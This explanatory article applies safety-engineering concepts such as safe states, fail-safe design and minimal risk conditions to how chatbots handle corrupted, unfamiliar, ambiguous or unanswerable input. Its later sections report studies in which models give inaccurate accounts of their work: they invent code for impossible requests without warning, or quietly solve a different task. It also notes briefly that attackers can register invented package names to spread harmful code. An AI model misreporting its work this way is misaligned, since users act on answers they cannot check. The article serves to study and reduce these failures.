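# Safe states for conversational AI models given confusing input

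## What a safe state is in safety engineering

A safe state is a condition that engineers choose in advance for a system to enter when they can't trust it to work normally. The term comes from work on machines that can injure people, such as presses, chemical plants, trains and cars. Conversational AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also be unreliable when people send them mangled speech transcripts, requests unlike anything in their training data or questions that have no answer. By default, they reply anyway. Whether such a model can have a safe state depends on what engineers require of a safe state, and those requirements are easiest to see in a simple machine.

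The gas valve in a heater has a simple safe state, which is closed. An electromagnet holds the valve open against a spring. When the power fails, the magnet releases the valve, the spring pushes it shut and the gas stops. Because the power loss itself closes the valve, no software has to detect it. A press that stops when a hand breaks the light beam in front of it also has a simple safe state, in which the ram is stationary.

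Whether a valve is safer open or closed depends on the harm the plant can do. On the cooling-water line of a chemical reactor, an engineer may fit a spring that opens the valve when power fails, because a reactor without cooling can overheat.

### Harm, hazard, fault and failure

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which is the part of a system's overall safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report that the IEC wrote with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), reproduces the main definitions. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In the heater, the gas is the hazard and an explosion would be the harm.

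A fault is an abnormal condition in a part, such as a spring that has rusted through. A failure is the event in which a part or a whole system stops doing what it has to do. The rusted spring can sit in its valve for years without causing a failure, until the power is cut and the valve needs the spring to move it. Not every failure is dangerous. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) contrasts an engine that cuts out on starting, which is a nuisance, with a wheel that comes off at high speed.

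A program that only writes text seldom injures anyone directly, so for a conversational model, the definition of "harm" has to be broad enough to include damage caused when someone acts on a wrong answer, when someone doesn't get an answer they needed, or when a model with access to other software takes a wrong action. The committees have broadened the definition before. In the edition that Ladkin discusses, property damage counted as harm only if it led to injury or ill health, but in the 2010 edition it counts even if it doesn't.

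These definitions treat safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so people may still sometimes get hurt in a safe state. Ladkin finds this unsatisfactory because the IEC defines tolerable risk by "the current values of society" without specifying who accepts the risk. When he wrote, more than 5,000 people a year died on German roads, and people kept driving. He argues that the definition therefore counts German roads as safe, along with every other country's. The 2024 ISO/IEC report refers to the current state of the art instead, which shifts the judgement towards engineers but still does not specify who makes it. A chatbot developer who calls a reply safe has likewise settled on a tolerable level of risk, usually without stating it.

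### Two definitions of a safe state

In IEC 61508, the safe state is a state of the "equipment under control" (EUC), the machinery, vehicle or plant that can do the harm. The IEC defines a safety function as one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state for the EUC" with respect to a specific hazardous event. In the heater, the EUC is the burner, and the magnet, spring and valve perform the safety function. The condition of the electronics matters only as a means of keeping the burner safe.

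In *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, Fowler (2022) interprets "equipment" broadly enough to include the flow of traffic along a road. He also distinguishes control systems from protection systems. A control system, such as the signals at a pedestrian crossing, keeps the equipment in a safe state during normal operation. A protection system, such as the heater valve, puts the equipment into a safer state even if that interrupts its normal work.

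Carmakers use a different definition. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. According to CCAM Taxonomy's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, ISO 26262 defines a safe state as an item's "operating mode, in case of a failure", provided that the risk in that mode is not unreasonable. The item is the vehicle system under study. This definition describes how the system itself behaves, whereas the IEC's describes the thing that the system controls. The phrase "operating mode" also allows for a system that keeps running in a reduced way. The words "in case of a failure" limit safe states to cases where something has gone wrong inside the system, which is a problem for language models.

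Both definitions are useful for a chatbot. A reply such as "I could not read that message" is an operating mode that developers can specify and test. Whether it is safe depends on factors outside the model, especially what the person does next. A developer who considers only the model's behaviour can build a fallback that meets its specification but doesn't protect anyone.

Fowler gives this point a mathematical form. He writes the risk reduction that a safety function actually delivers as

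$$\delta R_{act} = \delta R_{max} - \delta R_{c} - \delta R_{l}$$

Here $\delta R_{max}$ is the risk reduction that the function would bring if it never failed. It depends on what the function does and how well, and even a perfect function generally leaves some risk. The term $\delta R_{l}$ is the part of this reduction lost when the function does not operate although it should, as when the gas valve sticks open. The term $\delta R_{c}$ comes from corrupt operation, in which the function acts at the wrong time or in the wrong way, as when the valve shuts on a freezing night although nothing is wrong. Corrupt operation adds a risk that the burner did not pose by itself.

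A demand is an occasion when the system should enter its safe state, and a false alarm is an unnecessary entry. The IEC grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels according to how rarely they fail dangerously. Fowler's main complaint about practice in rail and air traffic is that assessors study these failures but neglect $\delta R_{max}$, which is how much good the function would do if it worked every time. Reliability figures don't measure this. For example, a chatbot that detects every garbled message but answers each one with a useless sentence is reliable but does no good.

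### Failing safe and carrying on

In a *fail-safe* design, the failure itself leads to the safe state. In train air brakes, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose applies them. This works only if the machine has a safe state and can reach it by giving up some function.

An airliner at cruising height has no safe state it can reach by switching off its flight controls, because that would be worse than most faults in them. Designers therefore make the controls *fail-operational*, meaning that spare computers and actuators keep them working after a fault. Pilz, a maker of machine-safety equipment, describes factory machines that have two channels for the same safety function, so that the function remains available when a fault occurs. Its method requires the user to show that the remaining risk stays below a limit set in advance. A fail-operational conversational model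 would have to answer correctly despite the confusing input, which nobody can count on it to do.

*Graceful degradation* concerns how performance falls when conditions get worse. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021), a survey of image-recognition systems, traces the term to systems that give up as little performance as possible when they lose some of their parts. In machine learning, the paper applies the term to inputs, meaning that accuracy should drop as gently as possible as the data move away from the training data. For example, a drone surveying land after a disaster might still report that an area is flooded when it cannot identify the type of land under the water.

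A *degraded mode* is a specified way of operating with fewer functions than normal. In many cars, when the engine controller detects an implausible sensor reading, it limits the engine's power but still lets the driver reach a garage. Designers specify this limit and when it starts, whereas a system's accuracy can decline gradually without anyone having specified a mode. A degraded mode may serve as a safe state if its risk is tolerable. The risk of driving slowly with reduced power is probably tolerable on a country lane, but less clearly so on a fast motorway.

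### The minimal risk condition of automated driving

In automated driving, the safe state of a whole vehicle is called the *minimal risk condition*. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, applies the term when a trip cannot or should not be completed. CCAM Taxonomy's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023) defines it as a stable, stopped condition to which a human driver or an automated driving system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash. The vehicle gets there by a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which may be needed because of, for example, a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, or a human driver who does not respond to a request to take over.

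Another reason on the list is departure from the operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and other conditions for which the developers built the system. A car can leave that domain with every part in working order, for example when snow begins to fall and the developers didn't design the car to drive in snow. The definition therefore covers a system in a situation it wasn't designed for, which the phrase "in case of a failure" in ISO 26262 does not obviously cover. Of the engineering terms so far, this one fits a confused language model best.

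The right form of the condition also depends on where the vehicle is and what has gone wrong. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might steer to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. For a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), the glossary suggests an immediate halt. The shuttle's view ahead is no longer reliable, so driving on to find a better stopping place could cause a collision. Stopping can also cause harm, and there is dispute over whether a robotaxi stopped in a live traffic lane has reached minimal risk.

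### Five things to specify

Specifying a safe state requires five separate decisions, as the definitions and examples above show, and the specification is incomplete if any of them is missing. A requirement that says only "the system shall fail safely" is therefore not yet a specification.

| What to specify | Gas heater | Automated car on a highway |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard** it guards against | Unburnt gas escaping | A collision |
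| **Trigger** that starts it | Loss of power to the magnet | A minor sensor fault |
| **Transition** into it | The spring closes the valve | The car steers to the hard shoulder and slows gently |
| **Behaviour** while in it | No gas flows | The car stands still with its hazard lights on |
| **Conditions for leaving** it | Someone checks the heater and relights it | The operator has to set them |

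The hazard comes first because the other four depend on it, as in the example of the reactor's cooling valve. The trigger must be something the system can detect, or something that acts on it physically, as the power cut does. A rule that takes effect "when the sensor is wrong" is useless if no component can detect the error.

Transitions should be specified separately because a system can do harm on its way to a safe state. In Fowler's pedestrian crossing example, the controller first signals traffic to stop. It signals pedestrians to cross only after confirming the stop signal and waiting for a further delay. An overriding requirement forbids the two "go" signals from showing together. A designer who specified only the end state, with traffic stopped and people crossing, would leave out the changeover, which is the most dangerous period.

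Designers easily forget to specify when a system may leave its safe state. If the heater's valve reopened by itself when the power came back, the flame would already be out and gas would flow into the room. The glossary's definition of the minimal risk condition describes how a car comes to rest but doesn't include a rule for when it may drive on. In a conversation, deciding when to leave the safe state is hard for another reason, because the next message may be clear or may only look clear because the model misread the one before it.

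### How a language model produces a reply

A language model is a program that predicts text in units called *tokens*, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again until the reply is complete. In the initial training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers to make the token that came next more probable. Dymond classes such methods as self-supervised learning because the data supply their own correct answers. A model with only this training continues any text in a plausible way, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses sample conversations and scores for the model's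 replies. In this stage, the model also learns behaviors such as asking what the user meant or declining to answer.

This procedure has no equivalent of the spring in the valve. The model computes next-token probabilities for random characters just as it does for a clear question, so the software can always pick a token. The model outputs "I don't know" only if training has made that sequence of tokens probable enough. Unlike a heater, which goes cold when it loses power, a model that cannot make sense of its input keeps producing text.

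### Malfunction and inadequacy

Functional safety in the strict sense deals with malfunctions. The opening part of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles* (2018), limits the standard to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of a vehicle's safety-related electronics, including broken wires and programming errors. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction, either because the function as designed is inadequate for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. For example, a car might fail to brake because its camera mistakes the pale side of a lorry for sky, even though the lens is clean, the chip computes correctly and the program runs as written.

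Dymond recalls that in the one game DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo lost to a champion, it was highly confident of winning until its opponent made a pivotal move. Its estimate of the position was wrong even though no part of the program had failed in the ordinary sense, and its confidence gave no sign of the error.

As in the examples of the lorry and the lost game, a confused language model has usually not malfunctioned. When someone asks it about an event that never happened, the servers run, the stored parameters are intact and the model computes its probabilities as usual, so a hardware self-test would find no fault. Corrupted input is a mixed case. A defective microphone or a bug that cuts off half a message is a true malfunction, but it occurs before the text reaches the model, which still works as built. The trigger for a safe state therefore has to come mostly from the input or from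 signs of uncertainty in the model.

A confident wrong answer is a failure in the engineering sense only if it departs from a required function, and developers of learned systems often have no written requirement for the case at hand. ISO/IEC list the lack of a prior specification among the problems of verifying AI, since the behaviour of such systems comes more from data than from a specification. A written safe state provides the missing requirement. If developers have specified what the model must do with an unreadable message, and it invents an answer instead, that is a failure and testers can count it. There is then a stronger case for calling it a design defect, or what the IEC calls a systematic failure, which has a definite cause and which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or similar factors can remove.

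### AI in the functional safety standards

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is the main attempt so far to connect AI with this body of practice. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it. The chapter on architecture discusses mechanisms that detect problems and switch to another component, and supervisory functions that keep a system within safe limits. Both ideas apply to a chatbot whose surrounding software can override the model's reply.

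The report also repeats the IEC's order of priority for reducing risk: first a design that is safe in itself, then guards and protective devices, and last information for users. TR 5469 concerns the second of these, where a designed fallback also belongs. The usual warning under a chat window that the model can make mistakes is information for users, so it comes last.

Compliance with TR 5469 is voluntary. The certification company Nemko explains that it offers guidance and prepares for a firmer successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 of the specification contains the requirements, and *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes it as a companion to existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance and part 3 gives examples of application, according to *New Work Item Proposal*, a notice from the British standards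 body BSI. BSI also reports that a joint group of AI specialists and functional safety specialists is writing the series. The IEC is meanwhile revising IEC 61508 itself. Its draft of the new definitions, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds terms for artificial intelligence, and the IEC then planned to publish in September 2026.

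All these documents are written for engineers who build safety functions for equipment. A general-purpose chatbot seldom controls equipment in that sense, so its developers have to work out the hazard, the trigger and the rest largely for themselves. The successor series to ISO/IEC's 2024 report, *Artificial intelligence*, is also unfinished. Voting on a committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, the latest step recorded for that part.

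## Kinds of confusing input

Developers have to decide which inputs should trigger a safe state. The term "confusing input" is too vague for that, because it covers at least four problems with different remedies.

| Kind of input | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrupted input** | A voice message that breaks off after "Can I take ibuprofen with" | The rest of the recording |
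| **Out-of-distribution input** | A knitting pattern in a shorthand that one club invented | A key to the shorthand |
| **Ambiguous or underspecified request** | "Book a table for six" | The user's answer to "Six people or six o'clock?" |
| **Unanswerable question** | "Who won the marathon at the 1940 Olympics?" | The fact that the war prevented those Olympics |

The last two rows overlap, since a question that lacks a necessary detail is unanswerable as it stands. They differ in whether the sender can supply what is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, which the owner can settle by weighing the dog. No further detail would help with a question such as what Cleopatra dreamed on her last night, because nobody knows. The Olympic question needs a correction instead.

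The same text can also belong to different rows. The dog's weight may be missing because the owner forgot it or because an app cut off the end of the message. Asking for the weight works in both cases, but only the cut-off message gives the developers a bug to fix. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, sorts failures by where in the system they arise. He observes that when a model settles on one reading of an ambiguous prompt, engineers tend to mistakenly blame its reasoning, although the confusion was already in the input.

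### Damage before the text arrives

Many voice products use a speech recogniser to turn audio into text for the language model. OpenAI's Whisper is one of the most widely used recognisers. Its encoder converts the audio into numbers, and its decoder, which is itself a language model, writes text to match them. When the audio contains little or no speech, the decoder still produces likely text, much as a chatbot does when given random characters.

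In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recordings on aphasia, a disorder that impairs language. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) recounts that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Koenecke's team classed 38% of these as harmful, for instance because they described violence or implied a false authority. Whisper invented text more often when speakers paused for longer. Long pauses are a symptom of aphasia, so the errors disproportionately affected people who already had trouble making themselves understood.

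The rates are far higher on audio with no speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. Zolkepli tested the large-v3 version of Whisper on 42 clips of room noise, and it produced words for 61.9% of them. That set is small, but the rates were even higher for 600 clips of music (97.0%) and 1,168 clips of other sounds (89.9%). *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Barański and colleagues had earlier found text in only 40.3% of cases for the same version. Such figures vary with the sounds, the length of the clips and how researchers count output. Zolkepli's figure is 100% for all three sets if a lone full stop counts.

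This is consistent with the 1% in the aphasia study, which used recordings of people talking. When Zolkepli searched two collections of online audio for failures, he found them in 54.70% of the clips from AudioSet, which consists of uncut YouTube sound, but in only 0.41% of those from GigaSpeech, whose makers had trimmed podcasts and videos to the parts with speech. What a voice assistant records when someone touches a button by accident is more like the audio in AudioSet. Other recognisers have the same weakness, though apparently to a lesser degree. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four of them on noise files that should have produced no text. They produced text for 25% to 36% of the files, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own system.

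The language model receives fluent text with no sign that anything went wrong. Many of the invented phrases are stock ones, such as acknowledgements or lines from subtitles, and a chatbot that gets "Thank you for watching" has no reason to treat it differently from a typed message. Whisper computes an average log-probability for the words it writes, which *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) describes as reflecting its overall confidence. But the chatbot can't use this number unless developers pass it along with the transcript. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a common program for running models, has no setting for rejecting transcripts with a low value. He considers a recogniser that writes a plausible sentence over silence worse than one that returns an error, "because nothing downstream can tell the difference".

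In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) listed phrases that Whisper repeatedly invents and deleted them from finished transcripts, which lowered the error rate. But this can also delete real speech, since people sometimes do say "thank you for watching". A version of Whisper trained on a lot of additional speechless audio wrote words for only 16.7% of Zolkepli's silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of the phrases actually spoken, against 69.8% for the unmodified program. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on silence together with synthetic speech containing the same stock phrases. His best version wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

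Typed conversations can lose text too. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a conversation outgrows the window, the surrounding software may drop the oldest part. If that part contained the instruction "I'm allergic to nuts, so leave them out", the next recipe may include almonds. Vinay points out that this produces no failure signal, because the dropped text is missing from the model's input.

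### Sound input and faulty computation

A user can also send a clear, answerable message and get nonsense back. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began replying with meaningless strings of words. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the fault to an optimisation that introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The inference kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic, gave incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics processors. OpenAI reported normal service about seven and a half hours after it opened its investigation.

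Anthropic had a longer episode in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's incident page, blames bugs for the poor replies and dates one of them from 5 August to 4 September. The technical causes are in a separate postmortem, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises:

- A routing error connected with the context window affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour.
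- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the output, so that an English reply might contain a few Thai or Chinese characters.
- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, disrupted the selection of the most probable tokens.

The bugs overlapped and had different symptoms on different hardware, and at first the complaints looked like normal variation.

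These were malfunctions in the strict sense of ISO 26262, unlike most of what confuses a language model. Analyzing the user's message could not have revealed them, because nothing was wrong with the message. Comparing the output with that of the same request on a machine known to work would resolve such a case. Developers also can't rely on the model to write a fallback such as "I can't answer reliably at the moment", because the same faulty step would have to produce that sentence.

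A blank reply is useless, but it is at least an obvious fault, because nobody can mistake it for an answer. In February 2025, for example, many users got blank replies after a misconfigured experiment overloaded OpenAI's servers, according to OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025).

Corrupted input can look to users like a faulty model. In spring 2026, people complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to a change made on 26 March. To save costs, the software was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. The servers running the model computed correctly on a history with pieces missing, so the input was corrupted even though users had sent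 nothing wrong. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find it.

Sometimes outsiders cannot classify a case. In August 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok reported that it answered ordinary requests, including one for a PDF, with gibberish. The only explanation in *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (McKay, 2026) was a post by the Grok account itself about a "rare temporary generation glitch", which McKay gave no weight. A chatbot's reply about its own malfunction comes from the same system that may be malfunctioning.

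### Unlike which data?

The term "out-of-distribution" comes from statistics. Researchers treat training data as a sample from a probability distribution, and an input is out of distribution if that distribution would rarely or never produce it. A photograph of a lorry is out of distribution for a program that learned to tell cats from dogs. When a language model has been trained on much of the internet, it is hard to think of a message that resembles nothing in the data.

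Probability alone does not settle the matter. A language model assigns a message of $n$ tokens the probability

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

which is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If every token in a 50-token message has a probability of one in ten, the whole message has a probability of $10^{-50}$. Nearly every ordinary message of that length is therefore both extremely improbable and new. "Unlike the training data" has to mean unlike it in some chosen respect, such as language, subject or format, and different choices give different answers.

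Whether an input counts as unfamiliar also depends on which data it is compared with. The text for initial training is the broadest and includes spelling mistakes, chat logs and many languages. The examples for post-training are much narrower. A language may have millions of words in the initial training text but almost none in the sample conversations that teach the model to decline harmful requests. Developers may also add a *monitor*, a separate program that checks messages for signs of trouble, and train it on a third set, perhaps a few thousand customer enquiries in English. A sonnet would be unfamiliar input for that monitor but not for the model.

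Whether silence is in distribution may depend on the speech recogniser. Nobody had checked Whisper's training data by hand, and according to the 2026 work on its hidden representations, silence, noise or music may have been paired with arbitrary text. If so, Whisper was trained on silence but handles it badly because the transcripts were wrong. Other developers train newer recognisers on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out the bad ones. Zolkepli argues that this filtering removes nearly every clip whose correct transcript is empty. The same silent clip would then be in distribution for Whisper and out of distribution for its successors, and he expects both to produce text for it. A chatbot then receives that text as an everyday English phrase.

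A familiar input does not guarantee a good answer, and calling an input out of distribution is incomplete without saying which data the input differs from. A tester can check whether an input is "unlike the 5,000 enquiries on which we trained the monitor", but would need access to the training text to check whether it is "unlike anything the model has seen".

### Unfamiliar, unreadable and unanswerable

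Suppose someone asks in Faroese how long to boil an egg, and the model understands Faroese well enough to answer. The message is unlike the English examples in the model's safety training, and a monitor with only English data would flag it. Caution may be justified because habits the model learned from English examples may not carry over to a harmful request in Faroese. But this request is harmless, and a reply that the message was unreadable would be false. Such false alarms would affect people who write in less common languages.

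Text with scrambled spelling can still be readable. If a model can work out what "Waht is the captial of Nroway?" means, it can answer "Oslo". The safe state depends on whether the meaning survived the scrambling. The model may still recover a plausible question that the user didn't ask, so "The capital of Norway is Oslo" is a safer reply than "Oslo" alone, because it shows the user which question the model answered.

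The most dangerous message may look normal. The dog's owner now gives the weight as "fifteen kilos", but the speech recogniser writes "fifty". At 5 mg per kilogram, the right dose is 75 mg, but the model calculates 250 mg. The model's arithmetic is correct, and the sentence it received was familiar, readable and answerable. Only the recording, the recogniser's uncertainty or the owner can reveal the error.

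The table compares these messages with two others, using ordinary English web text as the reference for familiarity.

| Message as the model receives it | Unfamiliar? | Unreadable? | Unanswerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question in Faroese about boiling an egg | Yes | No | No |
| "Waht is the captial of Nroway?" | Somewhat | No | No |
| A dosage question with "fifty" for "fifteen" | No | No | No |
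| "asdfghjkl", from a hand run along the keyboard | No | Yes | There is no question to answer |
| "Who won the marathon at the 1940 Olympics?" | No | No | Yes |

An input can be unfamiliar, unreadable or unanswerable, and each property can occur without the others, so one trigger cannot detect all three. A monitor that reacts only to unfamiliar text would stop the Faroese cook's message but let through the keyboard noise, the Olympic question and the overdose message.

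## What models do when uncertain and nothing has been designed

When no rule or monitor stops a confusing message, the model replies however its training has disposed it to. This is its default failure behaviour. Experiments since 2023 have found regular patterns in it, some of them dangerous. If the behaviour were arbitrary, developers could predict little about the harm it might do. Many machine-learning researchers had expected neural networks (programs made of layers of adjustable numbers, including language models) to produce erratic and overconfident outputs on inputs unlike their training data.

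### The best guess made without the input

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred faces, noisy photographs and sketches of objects that appeared only in photographs in the training data. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a second, simple model to distinguish the test inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 meant it couldn't tell them apart, and 1 meant it always could. As the score rose, the networks' predictions moved towards a constant value.

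That value was often close to the *optimal constant solution*, the single fixed output with the lowest average error over the training data. It is the best guess for someone who knows all the training answers but can't see the input:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $y_i$ is the correct answer to example $i$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty for giving the output $f$ when the answer is $y_i$.

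Suppose a program sorts customer messages, and its training data contains 600 about billing, 300 about delivery and 100 complaints. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave to the correct class. If the program had to give the same output for every message, the best choice would be the class frequencies, 60%, 30% and 10%, with an average penalty of about 0.90. Equal thirds would average 1.10, and 98% on billing with 1% on each of the others would average 1.85. A program that reverts completely to the best constant output gives 60-30-10 for anything it can't process, such as a garbled transcript or a poem.

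This happens because training fits a network's weights to familiar inputs, so other inputs get a weaker response. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives, called features, by these weights and adds learned constants. In the experiments, the features of unfamiliar inputs shrank in the later layers until the constants made up most of the output. Kang and colleagues also calculated what a network would produce if the features at a late layer were zero, and the result closely matched the optimal constant solution. Their mathematical analysis of simplified networks supports this explanation, under some further assumptions.

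The constant depends on what the network learns to predict, so developers can choose it. In one experiment, networks looked at photographs from ten classes and predicted the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A blind guess is right one time in ten, so the average reward for naming any given class is

$$\tfrac{1}{10}(+1) + \tfrac{9}{10}(-4) = -3.5$$

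Abstaining has the better average reward, 0, so a network that reverts to these averages abstains. The networks abstained more often as the photographs became noisier. Standard classifiers almost never did, because abstaining is never the correct class in their training data. On familiar photographs, the two approaches earned similar rewards. The reward-predicting networks work almost like the spring in the gas heater, because the weakening signal itself causes the cautious action, without a detector.

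This return to a constant prediction can also fail. Adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to mislead a network, produced larger features than normal inputs and pushed predictions away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effect on a network that estimated people's ages, but blur did not. The network's estimates rose with the noise, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

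Most of the networks were image models, and none wrote replies. The only text model was DistilBERT, a small model that classified Amazon reviews. For a model that predicts the next token, the optimal constant solution would be the frequency of each token in the training text, and a model that reverted to it completely would produce strings of commas and words like "the". Chatbots seldom do this, probably because the sentence they have begun remains familiar even when the question isn't. Their default behavior therefore needs to be tested separately.

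### From repetition to invented facts

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) deliberately made language models uncertain by asking for more facts than exist. For example, one prompt was a request for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. They mainly tested the Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained in the same way on the same text. In most tests, the model always output its most probable next token.

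Ivgi and colleagues found that models failed in three ways when uncertain, and called these failures "fallback behaviors", although nobody designed them. The models repeated earlier answers word for word, invented plausible facts, or produced degenerate text, which follows a pattern with small variations, such as a list of web addresses that differ by one letter.

The most common failure depended on how advanced the model was. Larger models repeated themselves less, gave more correct answers and invented more facts. This was true even when the prompt did not demand 25 answers: as the Pythia models got larger, the average number of repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7, while invented facts rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Longer training had the same effect. An early version of one Pythia model mostly repeated itself, and later versions replaced much of the repetition with correct answers and invented facts.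 Post-training on instructions generally had a similar effect.

Questions about fictitious entities have no correct answers, so a model can only fail or abstain. One such question asks for manga by Haru Tanemura, a name the researchers made up. On these questions, invented answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with under one billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. None of the Pythia models abstained.

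Within one long output, the order was reversed. A model usually gave correct answers first, then invented ones, and finally repeated itself.

One simple remedy, choosing tokens more randomly, reduced repetition but produced more inventions and fewer correct answers. Another, telling instruction-trained models to list only facts they were sure of, made nearly all of them invent more. The instruction-trained Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters was a partial exception to the overall trend because it often stopped early or changed the subject, but the share of inventions among the facts it gave was no lower.

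### Loops in reasoning models

Repetition became less of a problem as models improved, but it has come back in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave such models problems from a school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if one passage recurred at least 20 times. With little randomness in token choice, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and a related model with 32 billion parameters looped in 37%. Another small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems but only 13% of the easiest.

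One of their explanations is the optimal constant solution applied to a single step. Suppose that, at some point in the workings, the training examples make progress 70% of the time and restate an earlier fact the other 30%. There are ten equally common ways to make progress, each correct for a different kind of problem, and the model can't tell the kinds apart. It does best in training by giving the restatement a probability of 30% and each useful step 7%. If the software always picks the most probable option, it picks the restatement, arrives at nearly the same point and picks it again.

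Gibberish can also trigger runaway output. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often prompts of 40 essentially random tokens would produce responses that reached 20,000 tokens, the length of one or two short book chapters.

| Model | Estimated share of gibberish prompts with a runaway response |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% |
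| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.03% |

These figures don't describe ordinary use. Generating the gibberish differently changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold, and a safety filter outside the model blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. The way the models failed is still informative. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received a blank response. In the most severe cases, Eshra and colleagues saw responses in which the model wrote that it was confused or stuck, or that it should ask for clarification, and then continued anyway. Evidently, a model can write that it is confused without leaving normal operation.

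### Failures that nobody notices

Like a blank reply, a loop is obvious to the reader, and a few lines of software can stop it. An invented manga title looks just like a real one, and the person who asked is usually the least able to tell the difference. A lower error rate therefore doesn't guarantee less harm. Suppose a weak model fails on 30 questions out of 100, and 29 of those failures are obvious. A stronger model fails on only 10, but just 2 are obvious. The stronger model's users receive eight wrong answers that they may act on, while the weak model's users receive one.

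Recent tests suggest that most failures are now fluent. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 downloadable models, released between 2023 and 2026, on 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil as written. Some requests contradicted a mathematical law, and others named software packages that don't exist. The models wrote code with no basis in fact in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. In the rest, they found a legitimate workaround, such as correcting a misspelled name.

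Of the baseless responses, 66% carried no warning, 19% mentioned the problem but supplied the code anyway, and 13% solved a different task without saying so. Only 1.5% broke down visibly. In 43% of cases the code would run and only the description of what it did was false, so running it would not reveal the mistake. When asked about a nonexistent package called dotenv-vault-lite, DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the test, supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. An attacker who registers an invented name like this can put harmful code on the computer of anyone who follows the instructions.

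How a request looked affected the models' responses more than whether it could be fulfilled. Models handled 86% of misspelled package names correctly but went along with 94% of requests for well-spelled fictitious packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry. Unlike a misspelling, a plausible name gives no sign that anything is wrong.

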